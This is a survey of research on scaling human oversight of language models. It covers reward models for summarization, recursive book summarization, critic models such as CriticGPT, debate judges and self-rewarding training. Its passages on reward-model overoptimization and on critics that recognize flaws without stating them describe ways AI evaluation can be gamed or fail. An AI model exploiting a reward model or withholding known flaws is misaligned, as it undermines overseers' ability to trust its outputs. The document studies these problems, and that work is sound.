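| Supervised model, trained on news highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
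| Policy trained on Reddit feedback | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised model, trained on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |

On news articles, the policy trained on Reddit feedback scored nearly as high as a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were much shorter. It scored 0.84 points higher than the supervised Reddit model. Its summaries were 48 characters longer than that model's, which would account for 0.2 to 0.4 of those points, judging by how strongly each model's scores rose with length. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from what the policy learned about summarizing, which carried over to news even though the labelers had never judged news summaries in training.

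### More optimization, judged by people

To find out how far this improvement could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with KL penalties of different strengths. Human labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own, whereas later experiments used a simulated judge to measure quality.

At first, labelers liked the summaries better as optimization increased. Then their approval fell further below what the reward model predicted, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The researchers published samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting point. Its summaries were long, poor and full of quirks, but they still gave the rough gist of the post.

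The reward model's training data explain much of this. It had learned from about 47,000 comparisons, but the optimized summaries among them came from policies that had moved about 3 nats or less. The final policies behind the main results stopped at 14 and 18 nats, so the team was using the reward model to score kinds of text it had no human labels for.

Before training the final reward models, the team also added roughly 17,600 new comparisons, about 12,000 of which included a summary from a policy trained against the earlier reward model. The same remedy removed exploits in the Atari experiments. The published curve covers only the earlier reward model, so it does not show how much further the team could have optimized a policy against the final ones.

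Even an imperfect reward model was a better target than ROUGE, the automatic measure it replaced. ROUGE scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. When the researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the reward model to choose.

### Dividing a novel into passages

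*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) extended the method to books averaging more than 100,000 words. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had worked out the theory of recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification, managed the project. The largest model was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. A program therefore cut each book into passages, preferably at chapter or paragraph breaks. The model summarized each passage, then groups of summaries, and so on until it had a single summary of the book.

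| Level | What the model reads | Longest summary allowed | Summaries per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens | A few |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

The model's input also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to provide context from earlier in the story. The same model wrote the summaries at every level, because each step is a summarization task with the same format.

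Training followed the Reddit procedure, except that labelers wrote the example summaries the model first learned to imitate. The researchers began with passages from the start of each book, then added the first level-1 summary, and later used tasks from the whole tree.

For a level-1 summary, the labeler read the 10 to 13 summaries the model had received and judged which of two outputs condensed them better. The researchers told labelers to consider only these summaries, not the part of the book they covered. Labelers looked at whether an output covered what mattered, was accurate and made sense on its own. At higher levels, they also considered whether it described larger themes instead of listing events. To avoid rewarding length, they judged how well each output used the space it took.

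Dividing books into a tree of smaller tasks saved labelers a lot of time. Reading a whole book took a labeler more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour. A single summarization task within the tree took less than a fiftieth of that. In the time needed for 100,000 such labels, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books. They also made comparisons more than three times as fast as they wrote summaries, because they could compare several outputs after reading the input once.

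Comparisons became more valuable as the model improved. A policy trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons summarized passages about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. When both datasets were doubled, the policy that used comparisons was clearly better, even though its labels had taken less time to collect.

### A plot detail that disappears

A hypothetical mystery novel illustrates what a labeler at each level can and can't notice. In passage 31, during a long dinner scene, the housekeeper locks the garden gate and pockets the key. In passage 188, the detective proves that only the person with that key could have committed the murder.

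At level 0, the model summarizes the dinner and leaves out the key. A labeler who has read only this passage reasonably prefers a summary that covers the guests' quarrel. At level 1, the model receives a dozen summaries, none of which mentions the key. The labeler can't penalize the omission, because the level-1 summary covers everything important in its input. The same happens at level 2.

At level 3, the model reads that a key proved the housekeeper's guilt, but the earlier summaries don't explain why. It might leave the key out or invent an explanation. A labeler could still score the result highly for coverage, though anyone who had read the novel would see that the central clue is missing.

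Each judgment along the way was defensible, but together they produced a bad summary of the book. If each of the four levels kept an important event 90% of the time, and no later level could restore a dropped event, only 66% of such events would reach the final summary. In the earlier error model, labelers can lower *a* by catching mistakes from the level below, but here they have no way to detect an omission.

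Wu and colleagues describe real errors of a similar kind. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. The researchers also worried that summaries could miss themes that build up through many small details, such as growing resentment between two characters, because each detail may be too minor to mention in the summary of its passage.

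What a summary omits also depends on whether the model is told what to look for. In a small test, the researchers added a question about the book to the instructions at every level. They judged that the final text then correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 when the model summarized without the question.

### How good the book summaries were

To test summaries of whole books, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a book review site. The books had come out too late to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

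According to the paper's abstract, the model matched human-written summaries on about 5% of books, which would be two of the 40. The detailed results count summaries instead of books. Over 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, ratings that human-written summaries also sometimes received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Training on comparisons helped, since the large policies trained with a reward model clearly beat those trained only to imitate written summaries.

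Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the individual tasks at any level of the tree. This was partly because each level adds errors, and partly because the final raters compared the summary with a book they had read, while labelers within the tree compared each summary only with its immediate input. High ratings at each level therefore did not guarantee a good summary of the book, and the researchers could not have measured the difference without raters who had read the book.

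Labelers complained most about summaries that mixed up characters. In one summary of the novel *In an Instant*, a girl named Mo dies in a crash. In the book, Mo survives and investigates the accident, and the narrator, her best friend, dies. That summary scored 2. Many summaries also read as lists of events rather than coherent stories. The researchers thought more training at the top level might fix this, but they found training at higher levels difficult.

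Another test used NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts. The researchers gave the model's summaries to a separate question-answering model that did not see the original text, then measured the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. It scored 21.0 when it read the summaries one level below the final summary and 18.5 when it read only the final summary, so the last step of summarizing discarded information that some questions required. Earlier systems had scored between 6.2 and 32.0.

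The result is respectable for a model that had never been trained to answer questions. But GPT-3 did extremely well on the same questions without any summary, apparently because it had memorized the books during its original training. Such knowledge can also enter the summaries. When the researchers replaced the characters' names in a Harry Potter book, the model still changed "you-know-who" to Voldemort. Tests on famous books may therefore overstate how much information passed up through the tree, so the ratings of the 2020 books are better evidence.

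### How much the recursion contributed

Wu and colleagues found that more training on passages, the lowest level, generally led to better-rated level-1 summaries because the inputs to level 1 had improved. This fits the 2018 argument that every level depends on the base case.

Reward modeling worked less well on the base case, summarizing passages from novels, than it had on short Reddit posts, and the researchers later wrote that they should have started with shorter texts. A task can therefore be hard for a reward model to learn even when a person can judge it in a few minutes.

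There is much less evidence that human judgments at the higher levels helped. Policies trained only on the first part of the tree, which included passages and a single level-1 summary per book, did about as well on whole books as policies trained on every level. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

The researchers could not explain this decline. They had done little tuning of the largest models and could not rule out a bug or chance differences between runs. They also suspected that higher-level labels were noisier, because labelers agreed less with one another when the summaries they read were incoherent. If so, a poor model at one level makes human judgment worse at the next, and errors would grow through a hierarchy of evaluators.

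The book project is recursive reward modeling only in a loose sense. In the 2018 proposal, A₁ helps a person evaluate A₂'s work, and the person still judges that work on the real task. In the book project, the model that wrote the next summary and the labeler who judged it both worked from the lower-level summaries instead of the book. Nobody trained a helper to find a missing clue or tell the labeler which passage to check. The division into levels was also fixed in advance, so no agent had to decide how to split up the evaluation.

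Wu and colleagues considered a version closer to the proposal, in which labelers would judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and checking the original text when something was unclear. They expected this to reduce the accumulation of errors, but rejected it for the time being because their models could not read enough text at once and the labelers' task would have been harder. Under this version, a labeler puzzled by the key in the invented mystery could have searched for it in the book.

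The tree makes such checks practical, because a person can trace a doubtful claim in the final summary down through the levels to the passage it came from. Something that every level left out is much harder to find, because there is no claim to trace.

Training with a learned reward model on a single task later became more widely used than dividing a book into a tree of smaller summarizing tasks. Ouyang and colleagues used the single-task method for InstructGPT in 2022. Language models can now read a whole novel at once, so developers no longer need to divide a book just to summarize it. But a person still needs about 12 hours to read the book and judge the summary, and the book project did not test the part of the 2018 proposal that would help people make that judgment.

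## Model-written critiques that help people judge, 2022–2026

Under the 2018 proposal, people judge a hard task with help from a model trained on an easier one. Writing critiques is a natural choice for the easier task. Finding a bug in a program can take an hour, but once someone has named the faulty line, checking the claim may take a minute. Two OpenAI teams, both including Jan Leike, trained models to write critiques. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) covers critiques of summaries, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) covers critiques of code.

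### Rewarding a good critique

A critic reads a question and an answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. The critic needs its own reward model, because a reward model for code only learns which programs people prefer. A good critique names only real, serious flaws and leaves out none that matter. These aims can conflict. If one critique names a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another makes two correct but trivial remarks, someone has to decide which deserves the higher score.

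Training a critic is also a base case, because people must be able to judge its critiques unaided. Contractors reviewing ordinary programs often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, since nobody had told them what was wrong with the code. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. Someone who has planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique mentions it. To keep the bugs hard to find, contractors were supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

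Each contractor then ranked three model-written critiques and their own description of the bug. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and PPO trained a GPT-4 model, called CriticGPT, to write critiques that scored well. When using the finished critic, the team searched over 28 critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + c × number of passages criticized

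A higher c favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best labels for training.

GPT-4 rated critics trained without planted bugs much lower. But CriticGPT also learned from the planted bugs to leave out kinds of errors that were rare among them. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, CriticGPT's critiques were sometimes less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's until the researchers added the search.

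Saunders and colleagues used a simpler method without reinforcement learning. Their model imitated human-written critiques and also learned to predict whether people would call a critique valid and helpful. They used this prediction to rank critiques but did not train the model to maximize it.

### Half as many flaws again

The 2022 task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Labelers read a summary and listed every flaw they could find. Some also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time, and edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. On model-written summaries, they found something to criticize 78% of the time, compared with 54% for unassisted labelers, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

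Raising more objections doesn't necessarily mean raising better ones, so Saunders and colleagues tested whether model-written critiques help people find a known flaw. They had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers', so the assisted labelers did not simply accept whatever the model suggested.

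But at the same error rate, a longer list contains more mistakes. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4. If labelers had to use their lists to score summaries, some good summaries would lose points for flaws they did not have.

Apart from the planted flaws, the summaries had no ground truth. Labelers agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, and most of the extra flaws were minor. People could also do the task in about ten minutes, so critiques had little room to help, and the results are only weak evidence about tasks that people can't judge alone.

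### Flaws that a model recognizes but does not state

A critic is much less useful if it can tell that an answer is bad but doesn't say why. To test for this problem, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries, then chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model predicted whether each summary contained a flaw, and the researchers kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, a person judged how serious the critique was, and the researchers kept the summary with the milder critique. The discriminator-critique gap is the difference in quality between the summaries chosen by the two methods. If the first method chooses better summaries, the model seems to recognize flaws that it does not state.

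On summaries, the predictions selected better than the critiques, and the gap was about the same for models of every size. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own work, which was harder to criticize, but they also got better at recognizing bad summaries. On tasks with known answers, the gap was positive for logic puzzles and negative for six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

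A positive gap does not prove that a model is leaving out something it could produce. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might choose better by recognizing the style of a labeler who often writes flawed summaries, but that style isn't a flaw in the summary that anyone could check.

McAleese and colleagues had the opposite problem when they trained classifiers to tell whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the 10% of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still named the bug about 54% of the time. They concluded that a classifier was not a good way to measure a model's knowledge, and left the gap to future work.

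The gap matters for a hierarchy because a prediction without reasons gives the user nothing to check, as in Leike's example of a drug forecast.

### Planted bugs and natural ones

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing their source.

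Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. The human reviewers wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the programming library, and some of the bugs were hard. The researchers estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed around 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT.

The lead was smaller on natural bugs, meaning errors that ChatGPT had made and that an earlier reviewer had clearly described.

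| Critiques compared, natural bugs | First one preferred |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT and person alone | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT and person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Neither set of bugs represents the cases where people most need help. Contractors planted one set, and those bugs were more severe than ChatGPT's own. The other set contains natural bugs that a person had already caught, so it leaves out any that people overlook.

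CriticGPT invented problems much more often than people did, but less often than ordinary ChatGPT. In one example, a function was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The code checked only whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so a folder with a longer name that starts the same way would also pass. CriticGPT identified this bug, but it also criticized the function, in exaggerated terms, for only being able to read files. A programmer can confirm the first point and dismiss the second in a few minutes.

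When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting joint critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques by people working alone, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false claims. Raters preferred the joint critiques to those by people working alone about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's, so it is unclear whether they valued this contribution much.

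McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless, most of which involved no code. When it flagged a problem, a reviewer who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer gave such a low rating to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The comparison somewhat overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because the 24% figure covers only answers it had flagged, and its critiques may have swayed reviewers, who had no correct answers to compare with.

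In the one experiment where people chose between answers with a known ground truth, critiques did not help significantly. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which passed its tests. They saw one critique of each solution and could not run the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find one that worked, and they suspected that a single critique was too weak to find the remaining bugs. They used an early critic without the search step, so a later version might have done better.

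### When help makes the judge worse

People who believe a model is usually right may accept its mistakes too readily. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies with two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

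In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with a GPT-3.5 chatbot and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's answer. The discussion raised the odds people gave to the model's answer by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right, but also more than doubled them when it was wrong.

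Half the participants first read arguments for both answers. This did not significantly change overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis these participants were more accurate when the model was wrong. They also moved less toward its answer in general. So an argument for the other side may help most when the model is wrong.

Much of people's shift toward the model's answer was sensible, because someone who cannot check a claim should lean toward a source that is usually right. By the end, people gave the model's answer a probability of about 81%, close to the 75% that its record justified. Deferring becomes a problem when developers count the result as an independent human check.

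The second study gave people better conditions. Each of 106 freelancers researched 48 questions online for about 20 minutes each, or roughly 16 hours per person. Everyone saw an answer and argument from GPT-4. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check the argument.

| Participants | With research questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 74% |
| First wave | 72% | 74% |
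| Second wave | 75% | 74% |

The only significant difference was in the first wave, where people who had the help did slightly worse. In the second wave, Recchia and colleagues paid a bonus for correct answers and changed the instructions, and the disadvantage disappeared. The first-wave result may have come from poor incentives or chance. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong.

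Experts judged that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one of its six suggested questions was likely to point a non-expert in the right direction, but often fewer than half did. GPT-4 had to suggest where its own argument might be weak, and its choice of questions probably reflected some of the misunderstandings that produced the argument.

A simple calculation shows why beating deference is hard. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and the judge rejects a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. The judge beats someone who always accepts only if

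c / f > p / (1 − p)

When 75% of a model's answers are right, a judge must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones to do better than someone who accepts everything. When 95% are right, the ratio must exceed 19. An imperfect judge is therefore more likely to do worse than someone who accepts everything as the model improves.

The judge can still be useful. Suppose 75% of answers are right, and the judge rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The judge is then correct only 70% of the time, but 80% of the accepted answers are right. Someone who accepts everything is correct 75% of the time but gives every answer the same label, so a policy could learn nothing from those labels.

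Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more encouraging 2022 experiment led by Samuel Bowman, in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the advantage may have come from people relying on their own knowledge when they had the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This part of the advantage shrinks as models learn what the people know.

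### Labels from debate

In debate, models argue before a judge, who decides which claims are right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate produces better reward labels. One copy of a strong model answered a question and defended its answer. Another copy said whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model, acting as judge, then labeled the answer correct or incorrect. In the one-sided version, the judge saw only the answer and its defense, and in the simplest version it saw only the answer.

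The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from example grids. Hidden tests and exact solutions provided the ground truth. The researchers scored the judge's labels with macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for each label. For a given label, the score is

2t / (2t + w + m)

where t counts the correct uses of the label, w the wrong uses, and m the cases where the judge should have used it but didn't. Someone who accepts everything from a model that is right 75% of the time gets a macro-F1 of 0.43, while the imperfect judge described above gets 0.60 despite lower accuracy.

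The table gives gains in macro-F1 points. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself, for the one-sided version and for the debate.

| Task | Debating model and judge | Debate over one-sided advice | One critique over answer alone | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99%, 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88%, 91% |
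| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | −1.6 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +2.3 | 67%, 53% |

None of the gains in the last two rows is significant. In the other three rows, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than it did after one-sided advice. This helps training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the policy for giving it. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first message brought no measurable improvement. On code, hearing a second model defend its own answer did not help either.

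Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to check. Both conditions held in the first three rows and failed in the last two, where judges mostly summarized what the critic said. Five pairs of models are too few to separate the two conditions from each other or from general ability.

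The gain over one-sided advice in the first row also shrank under closer testing. A simpler prompt for the judge halved it, to 7.3 points. Using a stronger judge, the same model as the critic, reduced it further.

| What the judge sees | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| One-sided advice | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
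| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

With a critique, the weak judge did as well as the strong one. But in all three successful pairs, judges who saw the critiques scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts, so a developer could have obtained similar labels by asking the critic directly. The judge's checking may protect against a critic that argues dishonestly, but these critics had no incentive to.

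The critic was also a copy of the model it was criticizing, and it mostly erred by approving wrong answers. The two copies may have shared some errors, and a judge who relies on the critic would make them too.

### Claims that people can check

These results suggest that the harm from a flawed critic depends largely on whether people can check its claims. Suppose half of all answers have a serious flaw, and the critic identifies the flaw in 80% of these but reports a nonexistent one in 40% of the sound answers. Suppose also that people who can check a claim judge it correctly 90% of the time, and people who can't check it believe it.

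| Judge | Flaws caught | Sound answers rejected | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Person who checks the critic | 72% | 4% | 16% |
| Person who believes the critic | 80% | 40% | 30% |

The same critic nearly halves errors among people who can check its critiques but slightly increases them among people who can't. The bottom row would rank first if we counted only the flaws caught.

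The numbers are invented, but the experiments fit the pattern reasonably well. People had plenty of time to inspect short programs, and they removed many of CriticGPT's false claims about them. They gained little from critiques of hard programs they couldn't run. In the law, medicine and Lojban questions, people could look things up, but they often lacked the background to tell whether what they found answered the question.

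Checking a critic's objections doesn't help when the critic misses a flaw, as with the missing clue in the invented mystery novel. People who get used to a good critic may assume there are no flaws when it reports none, and search less carefully. Missing flaws was the debate critics' usual mistake, and it is also the most likely mistake for a critic that learns from people who can recognize a false objection but can't tell when something is missing. Planting flaws during training addresses this, but only for the kinds of flaws that people think to plant.

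A critic helps most when it is much better than the person at finding errors, but that is often when the person is least able to check its work. It is still useful if each of its claims is much easier to check than to discover, as with an input that makes a program fail.

### Training on assisted labels

None of these four teams trained another policy on the assisted judgments, so none completed the second level of recursive reward modeling. Saunders and colleagues listed this as a next step, along with training critics of critics. McAleese and colleagues called their method only the first step. They said the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without assisted labels, but they considered it too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data.

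They also said this might be wrong because a critic can remove some human biases but may introduce new, consistent ones, which could make the trained policy worse. In their published examples, CriticGPT twice objected to the way short programs handled errors. If it does this often and contractors usually accept the objection, a policy trained on their labels could add error handling everywhere, including where it hides a failure the user needs to know about.

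Researchers who checked the critiques one at a time might find every objection reasonable. They would notice the bias only by training a policy on the assisted labels and running its programs to test them.

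## AI reviewers trained on AI reviews, 2026

Some scientists now write peer reviews with help from language models, and some conferences publish their reviews, so future models may learn to judge papers from text that earlier models wrote. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the later models. It is one of the few controlled experiments in which an evaluator learns from an earlier evaluator's judgments. Unlike in recursive reward modeling, no person gives the verdict with a model's help.

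### Four successors of one reviewer

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model, to imitate reviews from 2018 to 2023 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Most of these reviews predate the widespread use of ChatGPT for reviewing. The trained model, the original reviewer, then reviewed papers from 2024.

Ho and colleagues next trained four successors, each starting as a copy of the original reviewer and learning from the same number of 2024 reviews. The original reviewer had written 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of these reviews, depending on the successor. The rest were ICLR's official reviews, whose writers may also have used AI. Each successor then reviewed 2,000 papers three times, using papers that the researchers had kept out of all training.

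The table compares the two extremes. Rating entropy measures how evenly a reviewer uses the rating scale. The researchers measured diversity by having another network turn each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculating how far apart the lists were.

| Measure | 0% generated | 100% generated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 6 | 33.4% | 40.0% |
| Ratings of 3 | 20.1% | 11.2% |
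| Rating entropy | 2.31 | 2.18 |
| Diversity among reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.142 |
| Diversity across papers | 0.610 | 0.579 |
| Agreement with an official rating | 74.55% | 72.53% |

An entropy of 2.31 bits is equivalent to using about five ratings equally often, and 2.18 bits to using about four and a half. The official reviews had an entropy of 2.38 bits.

Reviews of the same paper became steadily more alike as the share of generated reviews in the training data grew, but the ratings narrowed abruptly. A successor trained on 33% generated reviews gave a 6 in 43.3% of its reviews, and the entropy of its ratings was 2.14, lower than with 100%.

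The reviews could also become vaguer. For a paper on video generation, the successor trained on official reviews named an earlier method that the paper merely extended and another that it should have included in its comparisons. The successor trained on generated reviews wrote three times that the results were not convincing enough, without giving a reason.

### Fewer low ratings for weak papers

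The two-point loss of agreement looks small partly because the measure is lenient. A rating counts as agreeing if it matches any official reviewer's rating of the paper, so a reviewer that often gives a 6 will often match at least one of them. The average distance from the mean official rating also hardly changed, from 1.146 to 1.152.

The loss was much larger for low scores. When an official reviewer had given a 3, the successor trained on official reviews also gave a 3 in 36.0% of cases, compared with 21.8% for the one trained on generated reviews. The first gave a 5 or 6 in 54.7% of these cases, and the second in 68.5%. If developers used such ratings as a reward, a policy would be penalized less for poor work.

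More uniform reviews aren't necessarily worse. Human reviewers often disagree because some are wrong, and a model that gives three similar reviews may just be consistent. Nobody checked whether the generated criticisms were correct, and the diversity measures may partly reflect style. The main evidence that judgment got worse is therefore the low ratings, and some of the official ratings may be mistaken.

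Part of the narrowing may come from the team's choice to sample reviews at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely words even more likely. Suppose a model would give some paper a 6 in 50% of cases, a 5 in 30% and a 3 in 20%. At a temperature of 0.6, the shares become 61%, 26% and 13%. A successor that learns these shares perfectly and samples at the same temperature will give a 6 in 76% of cases and a 3 in only 6%, so the low rating becomes rare even though neither model has made a new error of judgment.

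The experiment also involved only imitation; Ho and colleagues did not train a reward model on the generated reviews or optimize a policy against one. Generated labels could do more harm in reward modeling, because optimization magnifies errors in the labels that imitation would only copy.

### A second step of training

To see whether the effect builds up, the researchers continued from two of the successors, one trained on no generated reviews and one trained on a mixture containing 33%. Each successor wrote reviews, and the researchers trained new reviewers from it on mixtures in which those reviews made up 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the total.

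New reviewers trained only on official reviews were about as diverse whether or not their predecessor had trained on generated reviews. The difference grew with the share of generated reviews in the new reviewers' own training data. At 33%, 66% and 100%, reviewers whose predecessor had trained on generated reviews were 3.0%, 5.1% and 7.9% less diverse on the same paper than those whose predecessor had not.

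Ho and colleagues interpret this as greater susceptibility to homogenization. A simpler explanation is that the exposed predecessor wrote more uniform reviews, which its successors then copied. This would explain why the gap grew with the share of generated reviews and nearly vanished without them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because each predecessor supplied both the starting network and the generated reviews. In either case, a round of official reviews removed most of the earlier effect, much as fresh comparisons repaired reward models in the Atari experiments.

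### Steering the reviewer back

Ho and colleagues then used activation steering, which requires no retraining, to try to restore the reviewer trained only on generated reviews. For 500 papers, they compared the network's internal state after reading an official review with its state after reading its own review of the same paper. They averaged the differences and added a quarter of that average to the last layer while the network wrote new reviews.

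Steering recovered 44% of the lost agreement, about a fifth of the lost diversity across papers and 13% of the lost rating entropy. Agreement may have improved most because the researchers chose the steering strength to maximize it on other papers. But reviews of the same paper became even more alike, with diversity falling from 0.142 to 0.132, probably because steering pushes every review in the same direction. This can move the average review closer to the official ones without restoring the differences between reviews.

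### Models that grade their own answers

In self-rewarding training, the same model writes answers and scores them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score one. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers, scored them out of 5, and learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. The team then repeated the procedure with the improved model as the judge.

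The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Yuan and colleagues report that its scores also came closer to human rankings. But GPT-4 judged the win rates, and the model did not improve on tasks such as mathematics and logical reasoning. The researchers concluded that it had mainly learned to use its existing knowledge better, and expected the gains to level off.

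*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a level at which the model compares pairs of its own judgments and learns to prefer the better one. Over four rounds, Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without training its judging. The model favored length both when it judged answers and when it judged its own judgments, so the researchers had to add a separate rule against length at each level.

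*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simplified case that helps explain both the gains and their limits. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability π(y|x) that the model already gives it. With a KL penalty of strength β, the formula for the best possible policy then makes the new probability proportional to

π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, its accuracy rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two. If its accuracy starts at 40%, it falls to 31% and then 16%. The loop strengthens whatever the model already favors, so it helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on the rest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, also warns that self-training can make a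 model worse even without a misaligned reward model.

### A judge that learns from its own copy

In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on scores from a copy of itself. The judge reads an answer and a list of criteria, writes out its reasoning, and marks whether the answer meets each criterion. The copy scores this reasoning from 0 to 4, and that score is the judge's only reward. The researchers update the copy to match the judge after every training step.

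The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, before training, at the step the researchers chose as best, and at the end. Figures are percentages except in the last row.

| Test | Before | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria, used for monitoring | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| All criteria on similar tasks | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 |
| Medical answers | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 76.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
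| Professional tasks | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 |
| Summaries (correlation with human ratings) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

The judge's reward used no human labels, and at first the judge improved on every test. After step 130, it kept improving on the hard criteria but got worse at everything else, and by the end it judged summaries worse than it had before training. The other two models Liu and colleagues trained finished within 1.5 points of their best results, so such a steep decline is not inevitable.

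To decide when to stop, the researchers used 100 prompts whose labels people had verified. They tracked

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

where A is the judge's accuracy on these prompts and e is the average error in the copy's scores, as a fraction of the scale. The error counts double because training depends on the difference between two scores, and both may be wrong. V peaked at 0.742, which implies that even at the best step the copy's scores were off by about one point out of four. The judge could apparently learn from such a rough reward, but people still had to supply the evidence for when to stop.

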